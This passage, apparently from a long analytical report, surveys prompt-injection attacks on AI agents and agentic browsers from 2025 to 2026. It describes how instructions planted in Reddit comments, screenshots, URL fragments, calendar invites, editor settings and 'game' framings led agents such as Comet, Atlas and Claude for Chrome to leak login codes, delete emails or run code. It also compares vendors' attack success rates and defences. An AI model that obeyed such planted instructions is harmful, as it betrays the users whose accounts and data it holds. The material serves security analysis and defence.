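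Neither result would mean that Zenity had stolen data from 3,000 companies. Some public agents, such as a bot that answers questions about opening hours, may have no private data to expose. Others may be able to read customer records but not send email. The copy took its instructions from an inbox, and the counted agents may receive messages differently.

According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, Zenity still warned that more than 3,500 public agents remained "wide open to similar prompt injections". Zenity based this prediction on one simplified agent, and Microsoft had already blocked the wording that worked on it. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros, who is instinctively suspicious of security researchers and thinks they exaggerate too often, found the Copilot Studio report sobering. That suspicion is more justified for the number of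 vulnerable agents than for the attack itself, which Microsoft confirmed and rated critical.

The security company Tenet produced a more informative count in June 2026. It planted instructions in a fake bug report sent to Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, Tenet said AI assistants at more than 100 organisations had run its controlled test code. The number is much smaller than Zenity's, but it counts organisations where the attack led an assistant to run code.

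### Other talks that week

NVIDIA researchers Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang also spoke at Black Hat on 6 August. SC Media reported that Lynch presented attacks on Microsoft Copilot, the data-analysis tool PandasAI and Cursor. She said Cursor's developers had responded with optional safeguards rather than a fix. Harang advised developers to assume injections will succeed and to distrust everything a model produces after it has read an attacker's text.

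Nathan Hamiel and Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security covered coding assistants and code review tools. Their company had used a flaw in the review service CodeRabbit to obtain secrets, including private encryption keys. CodeRabbit has since fixed the flaw. Hamiel argued that developers give AI products too much access because they expect the products to do everything.

*Invitation Is All You Need*, by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, focused on Gemini. The researchers used a Google Calendar invitation to make the assistant take unwanted actions, including operating smart-home devices. They also presented their work in Las Vegas that week, when Black Hat and the hacker convention DEF CON run back to back.

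David Brauchler of the security company NCC Group spent much of his talk on safer designs. He argued that a model exposed to untrusted data should not be able to read or change anything sensitive. His slides, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025), illustrate this with a shopping assistant that checks the weather. If the model that reads the forecast can also buy things, whoever controls the forecast can make it place an order.

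Brauchler's solution uses two models. The first reads forecasts and product reviews but cannot buy anything, and the second makes purchases without receiving that text. When the first model recommends a raincoat, the software passes only the product's identification number to the second, so an instruction planted in the text cannot reach it. The second model then asks the user to confirm the purchase. This confirmation remains useful because a dishonest review could still influence which raincoat the first model recommends.

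### Do only hard boundaries hold?

Bargury gave similar advice in his own talk: "Use hard boundaries." He had explained the idea in July in Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*. Soft boundaries include training, written instructions to the model, and classifiers meant to detect attacks. They work most of the time, but Bargury argued that an attacker can always find wording that gets through. An attacker needs a software bug to get past a hard boundary, and the developer can fix that bug.

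His claim was more modest than the slogan, because he accepted that attackers can bypass both kinds of boundary and that soft ones help where hard ones are not feasible. He also thought that hard boundaries made agents less useful, which was why vendors under pressure to win customers kept removing them.

Bargury named three hard boundaries already in use. Salesforce Einstein displayed records without letting the model read them first, Microsoft Copilot did not display Markdown images, and ChatGPT checked image addresses. By mid-August his own team had published ways around the first and third. The Einstein case also fits his theory poorly. Salesforce's software kept the records in the conversation, which let users ask questions about them, so the weakness was not an ordinary bug.

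Later reports from other researchers provide a better test. Three of the fixes relied on blocking an attack's wording, or appeared to:

- **Copilot Studio.** Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier. In November 2025 Capsule Security reported another injection, which entered through forms in Microsoft's SharePoint. Microsoft patched it in January 2026, but Capsule found that data could still leak, according to Claw Times (2026).
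- **ChatGPT.** OpenAI blocked Zenity's injection. In September 2025 Zvika Babo of the security company Radware reported a new technique that stole data from connected services including Gmail and Google Drive. OpenAI fixed it in mid-December (Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026)).
- **Sentry.** The company added a filter for the specific text that Tenet had used in its test, so an attacker might only need to write something else.

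Salesforce relied more on hard boundaries, which also needed repair. In July 2025 Noma Labs reported ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The attack began with a public web form and bypassed the platform's content security policy (ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025)). Salesforce responded on 8 September by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce and Einstein (BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*).

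Capsule reported another injection in Agentforce in 2026. This time Salesforce made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions. A list of trusted web addresses does not control ordinary email, so the attack probably used a route the list did not cover.

These cases support a narrower version of Bargury's claim. A well-designed hard boundary can block one route of attack however the attacker words the injection, while a filter may miss different wording. But a boundary only blocks the actions it covers. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, for example, would not by itself stop an injection from changing customer contacts, because that attack sends nothing to an outside site.

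The evidence also makes soft boundaries look worse than they are, because failed attacks are mostly not counted. Simakov had to make several attempts because of Cursor's refusals, and an attacker who has to send a new support ticket for each attempt might attract attention. Bargury reported that ChatGPT had refused to store a malicious memory planted in a Google Drive document.

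## August 2025 to July 2026: browsers and single techniques tested on many products

An enterprise assistant can reach whatever accounts a company has connected to it, while an agentic browser can usually reach every website where its user is logged in, which for many people includes email and a bank. On 20 August 2025, two weeks after Zenity's AgentFlayer talk, the browser maker Brave published the first of three posts on flaws in other companies' browsers. From November, researchers also began publishing campaigns that tested one technique on a whole class of products.

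### Brave's reports on Comet, Fellou and Opera Neon

While preparing to let its assistant, Leo, browse the web for users, Brave examined other products for comparison, including Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity. Artem Chaikin, a Brave security engineer, found that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, the browser sent part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request. He wrote the posts with Shivan Kaul Sahib, who runs privacy and security at Brave.

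Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, demonstrated an attack that began with a Reddit comment containing instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the user's Perplexity account. The attacker did not need a website, because Reddit lets anyone comment.

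Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity introduced a fix within two days, but Brave retested Comet the next day and found the fix incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published a post about it a week later. Brave then tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and added a note to the post. A retest covers only the attacks the tester tries, so a pass is weak evidence that a browser will resist attacks worded differently.

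The second post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, came out on 21 October. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image as faint blue text on yellow, which people could hardly see but Comet extracted and passed to the model. A filter that checks the text of web pages would miss these instructions because they are part of an image. Brave published the post 20 days after reporting the problem to Perplexity, rather than the usual 90, and recorded no fix.

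The same post covered Fellou, a smaller agentic browser. Fellou resisted hidden instructions to some extent but followed visible ones. The user did not have to ask for a summary, because Fellou sent a page to its model whenever the user told it to visit that page. Brave had reported this on 20 August and recorded no fix either.

Brave held back a third flaw at Opera's request. The Opera Neon browser, then open only to early users, read text that a page's code made fully transparent. Chaikin and Sahib's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* describes a hostile page that used such text to make the agent fetch the user's email address from their Opera account and send it to an outside server. Brave reported the flaw on 14 October through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Opera closed the report three days later as "Not Applicable", then told Brave it had done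 so by accident. Opera deployed a fix on 21 October, the fix passed Brave's retest, and Opera published its own account on 23 October.

Brave recommended that browsers keep page text separate from the user's request, check each planned action against that request, ask before sensitive actions, and separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing. Sahib claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, published on his own website, that OpenAI adopted several of these recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas. Atlas has a logged-out mode and asks before purchases, which fits his claim. But other security researchers were giving similar advice, and OpenAI could have reached the same design without Brave.

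### Why the same-origin policy does not restrain an agent

Browsers have used the same-origin policy to defend against hostile websites since 1995. An origin is roughly one website, identified by the protocol, domain name and port number in its address. The policy stops code from one origin from reading or changing a page from another. A malicious site open in one tab therefore cannot read the account balance on a bank's site open in the next. The policy also separates a page from anything embedded in it, such as an advertisement.

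The policy restricts the code in web pages but not the user, who can copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. An agent has much the same freedom because it acts on the user's behalf. A malicious page cannot itself read the bank's page, but it can contain instructions for the agent to read that page and send back the contents. This is the confused deputy from Rehberger's kill chain, and in a browser the agent may have access to every account the user has open.

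Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) explain in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that if an agent can read and act across origins, the policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. A strictly enforced boundary that browser makers have spent decades improving then depends on less reliable defences.

The two researchers, from the University of Washington, tested seven products by hand in late January and early February 2026. They built test websites and asked each agent the same set of questions, such as whether it could see a page from another site embedded in the current one. Atlas in agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet could. These four could also type into web pages when the user asked, which gave them both abilities an attacker would need to steal data.

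The researchers managed to steal data only on Atlas. In one version of the attack, they used an outer page to steal the contents of a page embedded in it, and in the other, they used an embedded page to steal from the page around it. The second version is more worrying because sites with private information often embed advertisements but rarely allow other sites to embed them. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused to follow the instructions in the test page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had not tried to write sophisticated injections, and they warned that a better one might succeed.

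Claude for Chrome, a browser extension with access to every site, had the most dangerous abilities. It could run its own code inside any page and read passwords that appear on screen as dots. At the other extreme, Firefox's AI Mode received only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. Brave's Leo and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge could not or would not act on pages. Copilot did read several open tabs without asking, but an attacker would have needed another way to get the data out.

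OpenAI declined the report because, according to the researchers, it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. That objection is strange, because the paper includes a working theft on Atlas. OpenAI may have been referring to the researchers' basic test of whether an agent obeys a page, in which the user told the agent to follow the page's instructions, something real users seldom do. Perplexity also declined the report, according to the University of Washington, and Anthropic did not respond. Brave, Google and Microsoft discussed the findings with the researchers. Microsoft had also helped fund the work.

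### Could browsers extend the policy to agents?

The security company Trail of Bits found similar flaws in several agentic browsers, which it did not name because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a version of the same-origin policy for agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation and apply three rules:

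- If the list is empty, the agent may contact any site.
- If the list has one origin, the agent may contact only that origin.
- If the list has two or more, the agent may not contact any site, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

These rules would have stopped the attack on Comet. After reading the Reddit page, the agent could have contacted only Reddit, so it could not have opened Gmail. The rules are hard boundaries because the browser would enforce them.

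They would also block much of what people want an agentic browser to do. For example, an agent that had read one shop's page could not open another shop's to compare prices. Trail of Bits describes its approach as flexible, which seems optimistic for tasks across several sites. Its simpler short-term suggestion was to run the agent in a separate browser without the user's logins, though the company admitted that this would remove much of the convenience.

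The rules also leave a gap on sites where strangers can post or send messages. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names and parts of other messages. One way to send this data out was through Instagram's own chat. The three rules would allow this because the whole attack stays on a single origin.

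In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how agentic browsers break the same-origin policy and proposed a way to enforce it. Even perfect enforcement might not prevent a subtler leak, in which one site infers something private from the choices an agent makes there after visiting another. This leak requires neither planted instructions nor a violation of the policy. For example, an agent that has just seen a low bank balance might pick the cheapest fare on an airline's site. *AgentTell* (2026) tested six models for this leak in 9,760 sessions.

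An agent's memory can also mix information from different sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Comet could answer a question by combining statements from pages the user had visited earlier. If one of those pages had given a false phone number for the user's bank, the agent might later repeat the number without naming the source. This attack also works without an instruction, because the agent only has to remember a false statement.

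### HashJack: instructions in the address of a genuine site

HashJack, published by the network security company Cato Networks on 25 November 2025, was the first campaign to try a single technique on several browsers. It uses the fragment, the part of a web address after a # sign. A fragment normally tells the browser which part of a page to show, and the browser does not send it to the website. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) found that some browsers gave their assistants the whole address, including the fragment, so an attacker could put instructions for the assistant there.

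The victim opens the attacker's link to a genuine site, such as a bank's, and then asks the assistant a question. Checking the site's name does not help because the page is real. The instructions do not appear in the bank's records or reach a company's network filters, since the fragment that contains them never leaves the user's computer. The design error is that the browser treats the address as trustworthy information about the page, even though anyone who writes a link controls part of it.

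| Browser | Reported in 2025 | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 30 July | False text and links, user's data sent to the attacker | Report closed, then rated critical, fixed on 18 November |
| Copilot in Edge | 20 August | False text and links, with a confirmation before a link opened | Fixed by 27 October |
| Gemini in Chrome | 23 August | False text, with links often turned into Google searches | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" |

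Simonovich also tried the same instructions on Claude for Chrome and Atlas, where they did not work, but he did not explain why. A reworded version might succeed if the models received the instructions but did not follow them, but not if the browsers never gave the fragment to the model.

Perplexity took 111 days to finish its fix. Simonovich could not reach the company at first, so he reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, which closed the case as "Not Applicable" because it saw no effect on security. Bugcrowd reopened the case after he sent more examples, but nothing happened until 10 October, when Perplexity admitted that it had mishandled the report. Opera had also closed Brave's report as "Not Applicable", as had OpenAI with Rehberger's report on Codex. Perplexity and Opera later reversed these decisions, which suggests that the people who sort incoming reports did not always recognise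 a serious prompt injection.

Google and Perplexity gave the same technique nearly opposite ratings. The gap is partly reasonable, because Comet could send a user's account details to an attacker, while Gemini could only display text. But false text can also do harm. In one of Simonovich's scenarios, all three assistants gave an altered dose for a medicine while the user was on what looked like a trusted medical page. Google's rating and Simonovich's tests both predate late January 2026, when Google gave Gemini in Chrome a mode that can act on pages. The tests therefore cannot show whether the flaw became more serious after that change.

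### IDEsaster: the editor underneath the agent

In December 2025 Ari Marzuk (also spelled Marzouk) published the results of a similar campaign on coding tools. He called it IDEsaster, after the integrated development environment (IDE), the program in which a developer edits and runs code. According to The Hacker News (2025), he found more than 30 vulnerabilities in six months of work, and 24 of them had CVE numbers. The podcast Resilient Cyber gives the same totals. The Hacker News names nine affected products, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, and indicates there were others.

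Marzuk examined the underlying editor, which several competing products share, whereas Rehberger had mostly attacked the agent's own tools and settings. Marzuk said that vendors "treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years." Developers had long considered features of these editors safe because only a person could use them, but once an agent can edit files, anyone who can plant text for the agent to read may be able to use them too.

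One group of flaws leaked data. An editor can check a data file's format by downloading a description of that format from a web address in the file. If planted instructions make the agent write an address containing private data into the file, the editor sends out that data when it requests the description. The image leak works the same way, but blocking images in the chat window would not stop this one.

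The other groups let an attacker run programs. An editor's settings can determine which program it uses for a routine job, such as checking code, and an agent able to change those settings can substitute the attacker's program. These attacks work only if the agent can write files without approval, but The Hacker News reported that the tools allowed this by default inside the project folder. Requiring approval for settings changes, as Microsoft and AWS did after Rehberger's reports, is harder here because the vendor may not have written the editor and must recheck it after each change.

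The 24 CVE numbers are a poor measure of how many new problems Marzuk found. One of them, CVE-2025-53773, belongs to the Copilot flaw from the Month of AI Bugs, so adding the two campaigns' totals would count it twice. The count also omits flaws in some products. The leak through format descriptions received a CVE number in Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains' Junie, but not in Copilot or Kiro. Anthropic addressed it in Claude Code with a security warning.

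Marzuk told The Hacker News that he was most surprised that the attacks affected "each and every AI IDE tested". Resilient Cyber reports that he works at Microsoft, which makes one of the affected products, so he had no obvious commercial reason to include that product.

### BioShocking: a false account of the task

LayerX, the security company that reported a flaw in Atlas in October 2025, announced a technique called BioShocking on 29 June 2026, according to its own list of posts. A web page presents the agent's task as a game in which the normal rules do not apply, and the agent then treats a harmful action as part of the game. In the demonstration, the user asked the agent to play, and the agent copied login details from a test account on GitHub and gave them to the page.

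LayerX reported success on all six products it listed, and described the vendors' responses as follows:

- **ChatGPT Atlas.** LayerX reported the flaw on 30 October 2025, and OpenAI fixed it.
- **Comet.** LayerX reported it on 20 October 2025. Perplexity closed or ignored the report.
- **Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.** LayerX contacted all three makers on 30 October 2025 and received no response.
- **Claude for Chrome.** LayerX reported it on 26 January 2026. Anthropic tried to fix it, but the patch failed.

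LayerX published about eight months after most of these reports and five months after the report to Anthropic. Brave had given Perplexity much less time. Five of the six products still had no working fix when LayerX published.

The report gives little detail about the tests, such as how many attempts each product needed. It also doesn't describe OpenAI's fix, which may block only this particular game. LayerX's strongest suggestion to vendors was that agents ask before reading data from a logged-in account. It also suggested that agents check whether a page contradicts reality, but this would depend on the model's judgement, which the attack had already fooled.

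It is also unclear how much the false framing mattered. LayerX believed that presenting the task as a game led the agents to abandon their safety rules, but it did not report testing the same request without the game. The user had also told the agent to play, which gave the page's instructions some authority, and an agent might have followed them for that reason alone.

### When every product tested is vulnerable

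Marzuk and LayerX both reported that every product they tested was vulnerable. They chose the products themselves, and neither claimed to have sampled the market. LayerX included three fairly obscure browsers but not Edge or Gemini in Chrome, and did not explain its choice.

Even if LayerX had drawn its six products at random from a large market, finding all six vulnerable would show only, by the usual statistical standard, that at least about three-fifths of the market was vulnerable. If 61 per cent of products were vulnerable, a random sample of six would all be vulnerable about 5 per cent of the time.

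The number of attempts matters even more, because an attack that rarely works will probably succeed at least once in enough tries. A researcher who keeps rewording an injection until it works will therefore list a browser that resists 98 per cent of attempts as vulnerable, alongside one that resists half. A patient attacker could eventually get into either, but the difference is important for most users because an attacker who fails dozens of times first may be noticed or give up.

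The claim is stronger for IDEsaster than for BioShocking, which depends entirely on how the model responds. An editor that downloads a format description from any address will do it every time, and because products share editors, there is good reason to expect the same flaw in products that Marzuk did not test.

Campaigns that also report failed attacks are more useful for comparing products. The table compares the browser tests. An empty cell means the campaign reported no test of that product.

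| Product | Brave | HashJack | Roesner and Kohlbrenner | BioShocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Attacks worked | Attack worked | Refused | Attack worked |
| ChatGPT Atlas | | Attack failed | Attack worked | Attack worked |
| Claude for Chrome | | Attack failed | Refused | Attack worked |
| Gemini in Chrome | | False text only | Refused | |
| Copilot in Edge | | False text only | Did not act on pages | |
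| Fellou | Visible text worked, some resistance to hidden text | | | Attack worked |
| Opera Neon | Attack worked | | | |
| Genspark, Sigma | | | | Attack worked |
| Brave Leo, Firefox AI Mode | | | Did not act on pages | |

Resisting one attack was a poor predictor of resisting another. Claude for Chrome refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple instruction within weeks of LayerX reporting a successful attack on it. Atlas withstood HashJack but not the other two attacks. Leo and Firefox's AI Mode are the only products in the table with no successful attack, but their agents did not act on pages, and each faced only one of the campaigns. Brave had not yet given Leo the abilities that made its competitors vulnerable, so Brave's series doesn't show that the company could build a safer agent.

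Simonovich's negative results are also limited, because he did not report adapting his instructions to the two browsers that resisted them, as an attacker would. He ran the same instructions on all five browsers, which makes the comparison fair. Adapting the attack to each product is a better test of whether it can be broken, but it shows less about which product is hardest to break. A good campaign would report both kinds of test and the number of attempts, but none of these did. Some vendors do count attempts when they publish attack success rates for browser agents, though they choose the tests themselves.

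The record of Perplexity's Comet browser looks the worst, but Comet also attracted the most attention, so the number of reports may partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws. Schneier had accepted the same caution about Internet Explorer in 2006. Brave, Cato Networks and LayerX all reported flaws in Comet between July and October 2025, and Zenity followed in March 2026 with the first report of its PleaseFix campaign. Perplexity's slow handling of HashJack is better evidence against the company than the number of reports, because it does not depend on how much attention Comet received.

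Press coverage can add further selection. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) grouped four pieces of research from about ten days under a headline that described them as sharing one flaw. In one, Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could forge a click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, because the product did not check whether the click was real. This is an ordinary programming mistake that Anthropic could correct without solving prompt injection, and the attack needed no planted text.

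## August 2025 to July 2026: the attack success rates vendors published

The disclosure campaigns mostly recorded attacks that worked. Calculating an attack success rate also requires counting the attacks that fail, which vendors can do. Anthropic published most of the available rates. It published its first for a browser agent, the extension then called Claude for Chrome, on 26 August 2025, while Rehberger was still publishing the Month of AI Bugs. OpenAI described how it attacked its own Atlas browser but gave no rate.

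Anthropic's newest models resisted the same attacks much better than older ones did. But the company replaced its tests as its models mastered them, so attack success rates usually can't be compared from one year to the next.

### The figures by date

Most of the numbers come from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models. For some tests, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan, a security company that runs competitions in attacking AI models and sells an automated attacker. A scenario is a simulated task with an attack planted in it, and the attacker usually gets several attempts at each one. Safeguards are defences added around the model, such as classifiers that scan incoming text.

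The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The system card results, except the browser results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, are for models using extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

| Date | Vendor, product or model | Size of test | Could the attacker adapt? | Without added safeguards | With safeguards | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic, Claude for Chrome | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% | Anthropic |
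| November 2025 | Anthropic, Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | 100 attempts per scenario | Yes | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, Opus 4.5, coding | 200 attempts per scenario | Yes | 0.3% | Not tested | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacker |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Atlas | Not stated | Yes | No rate given | No rate given | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Opus 4.6, browser | 389 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Yes | 0.49% | 0.08% | Anthropic |
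| February 2026 | Anthropic, Opus 4.6, coding | 200 attempts per scenario | Yes | 0% | 0% | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacker |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic, Opus 4.8, browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | To an earlier model | 31.5% | 0.5% | Anthropic, with hired attackers |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic, Opus 4.8, coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | To earlier models | 7.03% | 2.09% | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacker |
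| Mid-2026 | Anthropic, Sonnet 5, several tasks | 11 scenarios, open contest | Yes | 0.19% | Not tested | Gray Swan and Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | To an earlier model | 3.70% | 0% | Anthropic, with hired attackers |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Opus 5, coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | To earlier models | 0.56% | 0.18% | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacker |

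### Claude for Chrome in August 2025

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* gives the often-quoted attack success rates of 23.6 per cent before the company added new safeguards and 11.2 per cent afterwards. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from an employer asked for old emails to be deleted and said no confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted the user's emails. With the new safeguards, Claude identified the message as likely phishing and did not act on it.

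Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic measured it in an experimental autonomous mode, while by default Claude asked the user before it published, bought or shared anything sensitive, so the figure does not describe what most users of the pilot would have experienced. Anthropic also blocked Claude from some kinds of website, including financial services, and limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers. The rate still supports Willison's objection to letting such an agent act without supervision.

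Anthropic separately tested four kinds of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields, in a tab's title or in the text of a web address. The safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7 per cent to zero. This may explain why HashJack, which puts instructions in a web address, failed on Claude for Chrome later that year.

### One model with three different browser rates

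In November 2025 Anthropic switched to an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each simulated web environment. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 without added safeguards followed 8.0 per cent of the injections it encountered. The safeguards from the August pilot, which had roughly halved the rate in the earlier test, reduced this only to 7.6 per cent, while new safeguards reduced it to 1.4 per cent. Anthropic wrote that even a 1 per cent rate was a meaningful risk.

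Anthropic then tested Opus 4.5, with the safeguards of November 2025, on two later sets of attacks. The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reported that 0.21 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.5 had succeeded. The test now had 389 scenarios but allowed only ten attempts at each. After Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported a success rate of 16.7 per cent against Opus 4.5 for attacks that professional testers had devised.

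The rate therefore varied about eightyfold for one model with much the same protection. Anthropic had also changed how it graded the results and turned on extended thinking for the last test. Thinking made little difference to Opus 4.5 in February (6.4 per cent with it and 5.1 per cent without, before safeguards), so the quality of the attacks probably explains most of the change. A customer who read the 1.4 per cent figure in November could not have known how well the product would resist skilled human attackers.

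Anthropic had brought in the professional testers for Opus 4.8 because attacks in the older test had almost stopped working. They looked for new attacks in more complex websites, and Anthropic kept 129 of the resulting scenarios. Without safeguards, 31.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. For Opus 5, the rate was 3.70 per cent, according to the figures Anthropic published with it on 24 July 2026, and zero with the company's strongest safeguards on. These safeguards, called auto mode, scan what the agent reads and separately check each action before it happens. Anthropic evaluated auto mode in Claude Code separately.

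Since both models faced the same attacks, the fall from 31.5 to 3.70 per cent is good evidence of progress. The zero is harder to interpret. The testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warned that the attacks might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. The warning applies at least as strongly to Opus 5, which Anthropic appears to have tested on the same 129 scenarios. Anthropic kept those scenarios out of training, but it adds successful attacks to a library it uses to train new models and safeguards, so Opus 5 may have learned from similar ones. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

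Press coverage was less cautious. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* specified that the result applied to Anthropic's own software, but its headline didn't mention that the zero attack success rate depended on auto mode.

Anthropic's help page for users of the extension states that its current configuration, with Opus 4.8, reduces the attack success rate to "less than 0.08%". Two results in Anthropic's reports round to 0.08 per cent. One is for Opus 4.6 on the older test, and the other is for Opus 4.8 on the harder test with newer safeguards, where one of 1,290 attempts succeeded. The help page names the newer model but describes a test that combines known effective techniques, which sounds like the older test, so users cannot tell how strong the attacks were.

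### What the low rates allowed Anthropic to change

Anthropic cited its improved defences as the reason it was confident enough to make Claude in Chrome available on all paid plans. That confidence also affected how often the extension asks for approval. With the same release, Anthropic let the extension approve its own actions if a classifier judges them safe and in line with the user's request, though users can switch this off.

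An attacker who can mislead the classifier may get an action through without the user seeing anything. Approval prompts have a weakness too, since people who see dozens of them tend to stop reading. But the change makes users depend more on the test results than they did during the pilot.

Stronger safeguards can also make an agent less useful by treating harmless text as an attack, and a vendor that wanted only the lowest possible attack success rate could block almost everything. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards with a version that cut false alarms in live use by a factor of 15, while the attack success rate rose from 0.03 to 0.08 per cent. Opus 4.8 was likewise easier to attack than Opus 4.7 in the coding test, and Anthropic defended this as a better balance between robustness and false alarms.

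### Zero results in coding and computer use

In November 2025 Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in computer use, where the model operates ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. This was true even after 200 attempts per scenario and without safeguards. Less than three months later, Anthropic reported that a stronger attacker supplied by Gray Swan had succeeded at least once in 78.6 per cent of scenarios against the same model in the same setting.

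The February card also reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, while in computer use the attacker again succeeded in 78.6 per cent of scenarios. Anthropic had strengthened the attacker for computer use but not the one for coding, although VentureBeat described the results as the same attack performing very differently in two settings. Against the original computer-use attacker, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had also recorded an attack success rate of zero. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether coding is safer.

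Anthropic's coding tests used a stronger attack tool starting with Opus 4.8. Gray Swan's existing tool could no longer find attacks that worked on Anthropic's latest models, so the two companies trained a new version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. The new version succeeded in 7.03 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.56 per cent on Opus 5. Anthropic told readers not to compare the Opus 4.8 figure with those in earlier system cards.

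Even at 0.56 per cent, a patient attacker still has a considerable chance of success. With 200 attempts at each of 40 simulated scenarios, that rate comes to about 45 successes. Attacks succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, about a third of the total. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that number would have been about 27. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and a developer whose work resembles those tasks faces a higher risk than the average suggests. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded in four scenarios.

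Anthropic argues that these conditions favour the attacker. The test attacker trains on the test scenarios themselves, whereas a real attacker seldom knows how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. This argument is reasonable for targeted attacks on a company but weaker for instructions planted on a public web page, because thousands of agents may read the page and the attacker needs only one to comply.

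The attack success rate also depends on the user's settings. With extended thinking off, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded much more often in coding (17.44 per cent, against 7.03 with it on) but less often in the browser (17.8 per cent against 31.5).

### Rival models in the same tests

Anthropic's cards also contain results for OpenAI and Google models. One set comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan, Anthropic and other developers built with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The organisers held a competition across 28 scenarios and kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. The table shows how often an attacker who could try 15 of them succeeded at least once.

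| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted these results and concluded that prompt injection is still impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Acknowledging this progress was a concession, since he had written a year earlier that no agent was secure.

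The comparison could be biased in either direction. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards, while the rival models ran on their public services and may have had some, which would favour the rivals. But Anthropic trains its models on attacks from outside testers, and its competitors may do less of this or use different attacks, which could favour Anthropic. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

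The best test of rival models was a contest that Gray Swan held in mid-2026. It offered people prizes for successful injections in 11 scenarios and hid the models' names from them. Anthropic reported that 0.19 per cent of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 0.19 per cent against Opus 4.8. The rate was 3.08 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 6.66 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Participants could adjust their wording after each reply, as Rehberger did, so the contest avoided the main weakness of a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic had not yet run such a contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

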